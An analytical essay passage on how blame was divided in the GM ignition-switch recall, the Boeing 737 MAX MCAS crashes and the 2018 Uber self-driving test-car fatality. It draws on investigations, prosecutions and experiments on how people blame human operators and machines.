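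A committee member at the summer 2005 review, which found no safety concern, did not know that the switch could disable the airbags. NHTSA also agreed that a stall was not necessarily a safety defect. But GM's notice to dealers already mentioned a "loss of electrical systems". Asking which systems would have been easy, and not asking was negligent. The reviewers also knew enough to worry without the airbags, because losing power steering could itself justify a recall. GM recalled Cobalts in March 2010 for a different fault that affected only the power steering. There is no sign that the reviewers chose to remain ignorant. Valukas listed a lack of training among GM's failures, so some of the blame may belong to whoever decided what its safety engineers needed to learn about the cars.

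GM's safety attorney approved the 2005 press statement about keys turning off Cobalts. In July 2011 the same attorney saw photographs of Cobalt crashes and heard that the ignition had often been in Accessory or Off. ACC Docket defends GM's in-house lawyers by arguing that a trend may be obvious only in hindsight. That is fair for the early cases, which arrived one at a time, but less convincing by 2011, when GM's outside counsel had warned of punitive damages. Still, the attorney could hardly be blamed for forgetting a six-year-old press statement. Ignorance was no longer an excuse after March 2012, when the attorney learned of the probable cause. The attorney did ask a vice president to push the matter forward, which is some mitigation and shows that the attorney did not simply ignore the problem.

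Barra became chief executive in January 2014. She testified that she learned in December 2013 that GM was studying a problem with the Cobalt, and on 31 January that it involved the ignition switch. Valukas found no evidence that she had known earlier, and nothing suggests that she deliberately avoided finding out. It is harder to say whether she was negligent. She had run global product development since 2011, and an executive who worked on the airbag problem in 2012 reported to her for part of the time. She also described the "GM nod", in which people agree to a plan and then ignore it. A senior manager who has noticed this habit has reason to check what happens to safety problems, but the published evidence does not show when she noticed it. If the design of the recall process was to blame, the executives who ran GM before her are at least as responsible as she is.

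### Adding up what employees know

Under American law, a company generally knows what an employee learns on the job. Some courts have gone further and added together what different employees know. The best-known case of this collective knowledge doctrine is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size but did not. The judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction because otherwise a company could avoid guilt by dividing up its work so that no single employee knew enough.

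GM in 2005 fits the doctrine well. Some employees knew that the key could slip out of Run, and others knew that the airbags would not work when it did. If their knowledge is combined, GM knew that the switch could disable the airbags, although apparently no employee had drawn that conclusion.

Critics object that the doctrine finds a guilty mind that nobody had. Two people can each know one premise of an argument without either of them drawing the conclusion. This matters most for crimes such as fraud, because nobody can intend to hide a danger that nobody has noticed. In 2010 a federal appeals court accepted much of this objection in a case against Science Applications International Corporation, a government contractor. It ruled that a jury could not combine what innocent employees knew to find that the company knew its claims for payment were false. Even in the bank's case, the jury had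 to find separately that the bank had acted wilfully, though the judge said that flagrant indifference by the organization could count as wilfulness.

The doctrine makes more sense as an account of what a company *should* have known. GM could have discovered the danger in 2005 by asking its own staff, and it was negligent in having no reliable way to do so. That negligence is serious, but it is not the same as knowing about the danger.

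Prosecutors did not need the doctrine against GM because they dated the concealment from the spring of 2012, when particular employees knew about both the switch and the airbags. Dating it from 2005 would have required something much like the doctrine. The later date also excluded most of the deaths that GM had acknowledged, which happened before anyone at the company is known to have understood the whole problem.

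### Who paid

GM at first knew of 13 deaths (Fortune, 2015). The compensation fund it set up under Kenneth Feinberg, an outside lawyer, recognized 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The fund paid $594 million and accepted fewer than 10 percent of 4,343 claims (Insurance Journal, 2015). Its death count was higher than GM's partly because it used a more generous test. It made no technical evaluations and ignored any negligence by drivers (Autoblog, 2015), so it did not establish that the switch caused all 124 deaths.

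GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer. It also paid NHTSA $35 million, the maximum penalty for failing to report the defect. In September 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged the company with concealing the defect from its regulator and with wire fraud, partly because dealers had sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch under a GM safety certificate. The prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if GM kept to the terms.

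Prosecutors charged no individual (PropertyCasualty360, 2015). Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect, and the duty to report belonged to the company. The settlement gave employees no immunity, so prosecutors could still have charged someone with fraud, but they would have had to prove that person's intent when many people had each postponed action. Their statement of facts identifies the people involved only by job title.

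DeGette told Barra that, according to someone close to GM, the dismissals had made employees more afraid of losing their jobs. Barra replied that the company now had a programme to encourage and recognize people who reported safety problems.

Valukas also recommended that GM stop closing engineering inquiries without action unless named individuals signed off, and Barra agreed. Under such a rule in 2005, a particular person would have had to reject the performance manager's warning about steering and brakes and sign off on the judgment that a car could safely shut off in traffic. The rule would not have revealed that the airbags would fail.

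## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control software

Before the 737 MAX had carried any passengers, engineers at Boeing asked about the fault that would later bring down two of the airliners, whereas at General Motors apparently nobody connected the ignition switch with the airbags until years after the cars went on sale. The Boeing engineers' colleagues gave reassuring answers, and the design went ahead. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

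Much of the evidence about who knew what comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. They harshly criticize both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, but they quote the internal emails at length and usually give Boeing's reply.

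### What the software was for

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher up. As a result, adding thrust when the nose was already high pushed it up further, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The control column also became too easy to pull in one steep test manoeuvre, but the FAA requires a smooth feel. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

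MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots.

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the angle of attack still appeared too large, MCAS could activate again.

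Every 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one on each flight. The sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment sometimes damage them. Boeing's earlier MCAS, built for a military refuelling tanker, had more safeguards. It used two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

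### The two flights

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention the stabilizer or that the crew had cut its power, so the next day's crew did not know that this had worked. MCAS activated more than 20 times before they lost control.

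Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither mentioned MCAS, which Boeing first described to airlines on 10 November. In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On the Ethiopian flight, a sensor failed soon after take-off and MCAS activated four times. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

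In simulator tests of the fault, Indonesian investigators found that two activations of the software were enough to make the control column too heavy to move if the pilot did nothing to counter them. This counts against the view of some commentators that the pilots were to blame.

### What people at Boeing knew

Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would treat a false activation as a "runaway stabilizer", a known emergency, and cut the power within about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one Boeing pilot managed this with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

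One engineer then asked colleagues whether they should rate the failure as catastrophic, in case some pilots did not recognize it in time. The rating affected the number of sensors, because FAA guidance rules out designs in which a single failed part can cause a catastrophe. Boeing settled on the lower rating of "hazardous", which depended on trained pilots working well together, and did not add a second sensor. The ten-second result appeared in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. According to the committee, Boeing found no record of sending any of them to the FAA.

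Meanwhile, other people at Boeing were trying to minimize training. A central goal of the programme was that existing 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training. In 2013 a group of employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

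Boeing says in its defence that its staff told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and also described it as new. The committee accepts both this and that MCAS was technically part of the Speed Trim system. But it objects that describing MCAS as part of that system drew attention away from a function that no commercial aircraft had used before.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

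Teal told investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although he supervised none of them. Leverkuhn had not heard about the test pilot's slow response either.

Some of those engineers had noticed the danger. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments, and the same engineer asked for a closer look. When someone asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another employee wrote that he did not think repeated activation was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end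 up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

Engineers and pilots discussed false readings at a review on 22 June 2016. They concluded that other systems would also react, that MCAS would have little effect by comparison, and that no redesign was necessary. In fact, the other warnings made the emergency harder to understand. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to MCAS and all the other alerts at once.

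| Who | Decision | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who rated the failure | "Hazardous", so no second sensor | Trained pilots who would react quickly |
| The review of June 2016 | No redesign for false readings | Other cockpit warnings and ordinary piloting skill |
| Teal | Approval of the stronger MCAS | The engineers' advice |
| The FAA official who dealt with the manual | Removal of MCAS from it | Forkner's description |
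| The FAA's certification staff | Approval of the safety analyses left to Boeing | Boeing employees acting for the FAA |

Each of these decisions was easier to defend on its own than together with the others. The engineer who had asked about the rating in 2012 wondered whether pilots trained in MCAS, or at least aware of it, would react fast enough. Four years later Boeing removed MCAS from the pilots' manual on the grounds that pilots would hardly ever encounter it. Nobody seems to have had the job of checking one decision against the other. Boeing also did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after it made MCAS stronger, though that was an obvious time to do so.

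This is still not a clear case of a responsibility gap. The people at the June 2016 review were discussing almost exactly the right problem, and we can ask each of them why they thought a pilot would cope. Teal could have asked how many sensors the system used. By the time of the second crash, ignorance was a much weaker excuse for anyone at Boeing or the FAA working on the problem.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

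The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing it relied on "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who checked that designs met the FAA's rules. They were supposed to represent the agency's interests, but Boeing paid their salaries and a Boeing vice president headed their unit. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

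The FAA at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first in December 2016 and the second in January 2017, then certified the aircraft on 8 March. A review panel from several countries' aviation authorities, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the certification plans did not describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Separate groups at the FAA had received information about the system in fragments. The panel thought that if technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special study, which would probably have revealed the danger.

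Boeing says it told the FAA several times that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and that FAA staff watched it do so on test flights. That may well be true, but it would not have helped the official who approved the change to the manual, because that official worked in a different part of the agency.

Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, and 39 percent of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure". Some 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A survey of perceptions does not show that pressure changed any particular finding, but there is also more direct evidence of weak independence:

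- A representative agreed to the 2013 plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.
- At least four representatives knew of the ten-second test result, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
- The engineer who asked about the single sensor was a representative too, but raised the question only inside Boeing.
- In 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. A representative accepted a plan to leave the repair until 2020.
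- In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, the unit's deputy head wrote to the FAA that Boeing's reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training were still valid.

Some of this broke no rules, because Boeing was not required to pass on the test result or the engineers' doubts, and that is a fault in the rules. To report an unresolved doubt to the FAA, a representative would have had to go over the heads of colleagues who had already dismissed it, and few people will do that if they are free to stay silent. A duty to report such doubts would have made reporting easier, because the representative could have pointed to the rule.

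Taking the work back from Boeing might not have been enough, though. When FAA specialists objected that debris from a failed engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cable, an expert panel and a review board agreed with them. FAA managers certified the aircraft against the advice of at least 18 agency officials. Dennis Thompson wanted overseers to be knowledgeable and independent. Boeing's representatives had the knowledge, but even the FAA's managers, whom Boeing did not employ, were not reliably independent of the company.

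### The cases against Boeing and Forkner

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. On the same day, the department filed an agreement to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. The agreement stated that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it.

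A grand jury indicted Forkner that October. The most damaging evidence was messages he had sent to a colleague in November 2016, after he noticed in a simulator that MCAS was now active at low speed. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he then hid the discovery from the FAA. Two months after those messages, he asked the agency to remove MCAS from another training document. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the government was making him a scapegoat. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed two of the six counts before trial. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of the other four. Prosecutors never charged the second employee.

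The department had negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the victims' families. O'Connor ruled in 2023 that this violated their rights, but he attributed it to legal error rather than bad faith and held that he had no power to change the terms. The Fifth Circuit then rejected the families' appeal as premature.

In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, the department announced that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea that December. In May 2025, prosecutors made a third agreement, not to prosecute at all. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would in return pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation, and safety and quality measures. Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting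 an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. Insurance Journal quoted him as writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to reject it.

The families appealed again and lost on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that the dispute over the 2021 agreement was moot, because Boeing's breach had released the government from it, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had ruled in 2023 that their challenge was too early and now ruled that it was too late. His complaint about the outcome is fair, whatever the merits of each ruling, because no appeals court ever decided whether a judge could set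 the 2021 agreement aside.

In April the families asked the full court to hear the case, and in May it refused (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). No petition to the Supreme Court is known, so the dismissal appears to stand as of late 2026. The department can bring the charge again if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement. No American court has convicted Boeing, or anyone who worked there, over the crashes.

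Civil claims have gone further. An Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. In 2022 Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, agreed to pay $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors after the first crash about the aircraft's safety. He did not admit wrongdoing, and the claim did not concern the design of MCAS.

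### Why prosecutors charged only Forkner

Prosecutors accused Forkner of deceiving the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know. He had not chosen to rely on one sensor or made MCAS stronger. This narrow description of the wrong, of the kind Thompson recommended, pointed to Forkner because his job was to deal with those officials and his messages seemed to admit a lie. The reliance on a single sensor could not be traced to one person in the same way. It remained in the design through a hazard rating, several email exchanges and at least one review, and the chief engineer who signed off on the system did not know about it.

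Forkner faced trial partly because his words were on record, while many people shared the larger decisions. But other people's words were on record too. Minutes from 2013 describe a plan to influence what regulators heard and the motive for it. They are weaker evidence of a crime than his words, mainly because the planned description was technically accurate and Boeing also told the FAA that MCAS was new.

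The alternative explanation is that prosecutors could not have proved a crime by anyone more senior. This fits the public evidence about Teal and Leverkuhn fairly well. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and Teal could not have been hiding a test result or the software's reliance on a single sensor when he knew about neither. His ignorance may well have been negligent, since his job was to approve the main design decisions, but that would not make it fraud. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of FAA rules.

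Forkner's acquittal gives this explanation some support, because a jury rejected what looked like the easiest case. Prosecutors later cited the risk of another acquittal as a reason not to try Boeing, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. But the jurors may have acquitted Forkner because they believed other people had withheld information from him, which would not be evidence of those people's innocence.

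The two explanations are compatible. Forkner's messages and role help to explain why prosecutors chose him, and the difficulty of proving intent why they charged no one else. The second explanation is less certain for Boeing's top executives than for the programme's managers, because the statement that senior management had not facilitated the fraud was part of a negotiated settlement and no trial has tested it. Even the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found it difficult to know whether Boeing's silence about MCAS was deception or poor judgment.

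A civil suit may provide more evidence. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air accuse Boeing of overstating the aircraft's safety to sell it to them. They have asked a judge to order a former executive to testify about what Boeing's leaders learned during development, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. If those leaders knew that MCAS depended on one sensor and that the manual omitted MCAS, they would be harder to excuse than Teal, even if prosecutors still could not prove fraud.

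## The Uber test car and the blamed operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As with the 737 MAX, prosecutors charged only one individual, Rafaela Vasquez. Unlike Mark Forkner, who had worked at a distance from the aircraft that crashed, she was sitting in the driver's seat. She was looking down, although Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

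### What the car recorded

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the approach from the car's data. The car was going about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a spot with no crosswalk.

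| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
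| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 miles per hour. She braked after it.

The radar had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. A person who could not tell whether the shape ahead was a bicycle or a car would still have seen it crossing. Uber's designers had also left jaywalking out of the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian, even though Uber was training its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely.

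Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. If braking within a preset limit could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

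Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision, because with 1.2 seconds left, avoiding Herzberg already required harder braking than the system allowed. The earlier failure to predict her path mattered more.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

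### What Vasquez was doing

While the car was moving on public roads that evening, Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records from a streaming service show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

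Her explanations have varied. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used for notes about the car, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time. When she was sentenced in 2023, her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee, while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Reading work messages would have been less frivolous than watching the programme, but she still would not have been watching the road.

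An attentive operator would probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car towards the crash site and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

### What Uber had decided

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road, and the other took notes on what the software did. Uber then introduced the tablet, which made note-taking easier, and cut the crew to one. Uber told investigators that the smaller crew allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people. Vasquez had started her training as a note-taker and switched to working alone less than five months before the crash.

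The tablet could replace the second person's note-taking, but not their ability to watch the road and the operator. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed a television programme playing.

Uber had reason to expect that operators would use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against phone use, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem, so Uber probably missed other violations. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

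Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Its head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, despite having no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

Nobody outside the company provided the missing oversight. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test its cars with an operator on board, and the federal regulator only invited developers to submit safety reports.

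The engineers could accept a braking delay and a disabled factory brake because an operator was there to step in. The people who ran the tests then removed the operator's colleague from the car and seldom checked that she was watching the road. The NTSB does not name the people who made these choices, or say whether any one person considered them together.

### The prosecution

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of precautions against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign fault, though readers can easily mistake "probable cause" for a finding of blame.

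Prosecutors had already cleared Uber. The prosecutor's office for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, replied without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

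Polk wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety organization. Her letter clears the corporation but does not mention its managers. A prosecutor might well have found that no manager had committed a crime, but the letter does not show that anyone considered the question.

Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

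### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator protects the technology's reputation. Elish mentions the Tempe crash but developed the idea from two older accidents.

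In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down because of a blocked filter. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the remaining cooling water, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although it also described systemic problems. It later emerged that the plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the blocked part and had kept the reactor running.

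Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. They needed to lower the nose to recover. But the stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high, because the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus had begun to replace the sensors on this model because of icing, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

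Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely publicized accidents, when journalists need an explanation before anyone has studied the system. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped blame, because its malfunctions came to light slowly and the press heard of them after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Her idea combines three claims that need different evidence: that people blame operators too much, that the design of the system sets operators up to fail, and that companies benefit when operators take the blame.

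### Whether the design set Vasquez up to fail

There is good evidence that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and that the more reliable it is, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. The NTSB cites research showing this in air traffic control and industrial monitoring, among other settings. Uber asked one person to stay alert for hours while supervising software that usually worked. The danger was known in the industry. By 2016, Google had decided that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a human in difficult situations, and it changed the focus of its programme.

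Uber's changes after the crash also show that it had alternatives. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. It also created a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the software. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. The software may have needed more development time, but Uber could have kept the second operator and watched more of the recordings in 2017.

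### How much blame remains for Vasquez

Vasquez had little control over the software, but she did control where she looked, and she could probably have prevented the crash by looking up a few seconds earlier. She therefore met the control condition much more clearly than the operators at Three Mile Island, who were working with misleading instruments. The Air France pilots are somewhere in between, since they had time to recover but were getting perverse warnings.

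The research on attention only partly excuses her. Almost anyone's mind would wander after 73 trips on the same route. But the streaming records begin at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip does not explain why she started the programme. She may have learned on earlier trips that she could get away with it, which is a reason to blame her supervisors as well. Uber had already caught 18 people making the same mistake, so it was also the kind of foreseeable error for which Thompson holds managers responsible.

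The operator deserves substantial blame for not watching the road, and some for Herzberg's death, because preventing such a collision was the main purpose of her job. The managers' failures do not remove that blame. The outcome was unfair mainly because nobody at Uber had to answer in court for leaving her alone in the car with so few safeguards.

### How people divide blame

Experiments give some support to the claim that people blame operators too much. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some cars had a main driver in control and a second driver who could intervene, and either driver could be a human or a machine. The researchers combined ratings of blame and causal responsibility and counted the car and its maker together as the machine.

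In the version closest to the Tempe crash, a machine drove towards the pedestrian and the human supervising it failed to intervene. The human's blame score was about 70 and the machine's about 60. A machine driving alone scored 76 for the same mistake, so the presence of a human reduced the machine's blame. People rated humans and machines about equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain the reduction. When only one driver made a mistake, humans and machines received similar blame. The effect also disappeared in dilemmas where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

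These results show that people blame humans and machines unequally for similar mistakes, but they don't show which score is right. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, come closer to testing whether the blame is excessive, because they also asked how far the driver could have avoided the crash. They divided 250 people among five versions of a story in which a car suddenly signals its driver to take over, the driver fails, and the car crashes. In one version, the driver is paying full attention. In the other four, the driver either chooses to use the car's entertainment system or daydreams, for a shorter or longer time.

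On a 100-point scale, people rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points above the car's and 56 above the manufacturer's. They recognized that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not shift any blame to the car or its maker. Distraction added about 10 points to the driver's score, with no significant difference between drivers who had chosen to look at a screen and those who had drifted into a daydream.

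Beckers and colleagues argue that drivers who are less able to avoid a crash should bear less responsibility for it. This doesn't hold for people who choose to read the news at the wheel, because they are to blame for making themselves less able to react. The results are harder to defend for the daydreamers, and harder still for the attentive drivers, who also received most of the blame. Vasquez most resembles the drivers who chose to look at a screen. She was also a paid professional, so it was reasonable to expect more of her than of an ordinary car owner, though the car gave her only 0.2 seconds' warning.

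### Whether companies benefit

Avoiding criminal charges spared Uber a "potential headache" during several federal investigations (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019, *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*). Polk cleared the company 18 months before prosecutors charged Vasquez, so the case against her cannot have led to that decision. Early attention to the operator may have helped Uber, though nothing shows that it influenced Polk. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

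Uber also faced consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family, stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). There is no evidence that it kept an operator in the car to have someone to blame. Elish's idea does not depend on such a motive, because she allows that a crumple zone can arise by accident.

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would share the bias they had found and assign too little blame to the makers of faulty automation. A Florida case shows that this does not always happen. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned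 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot had been on the accelerator, and asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

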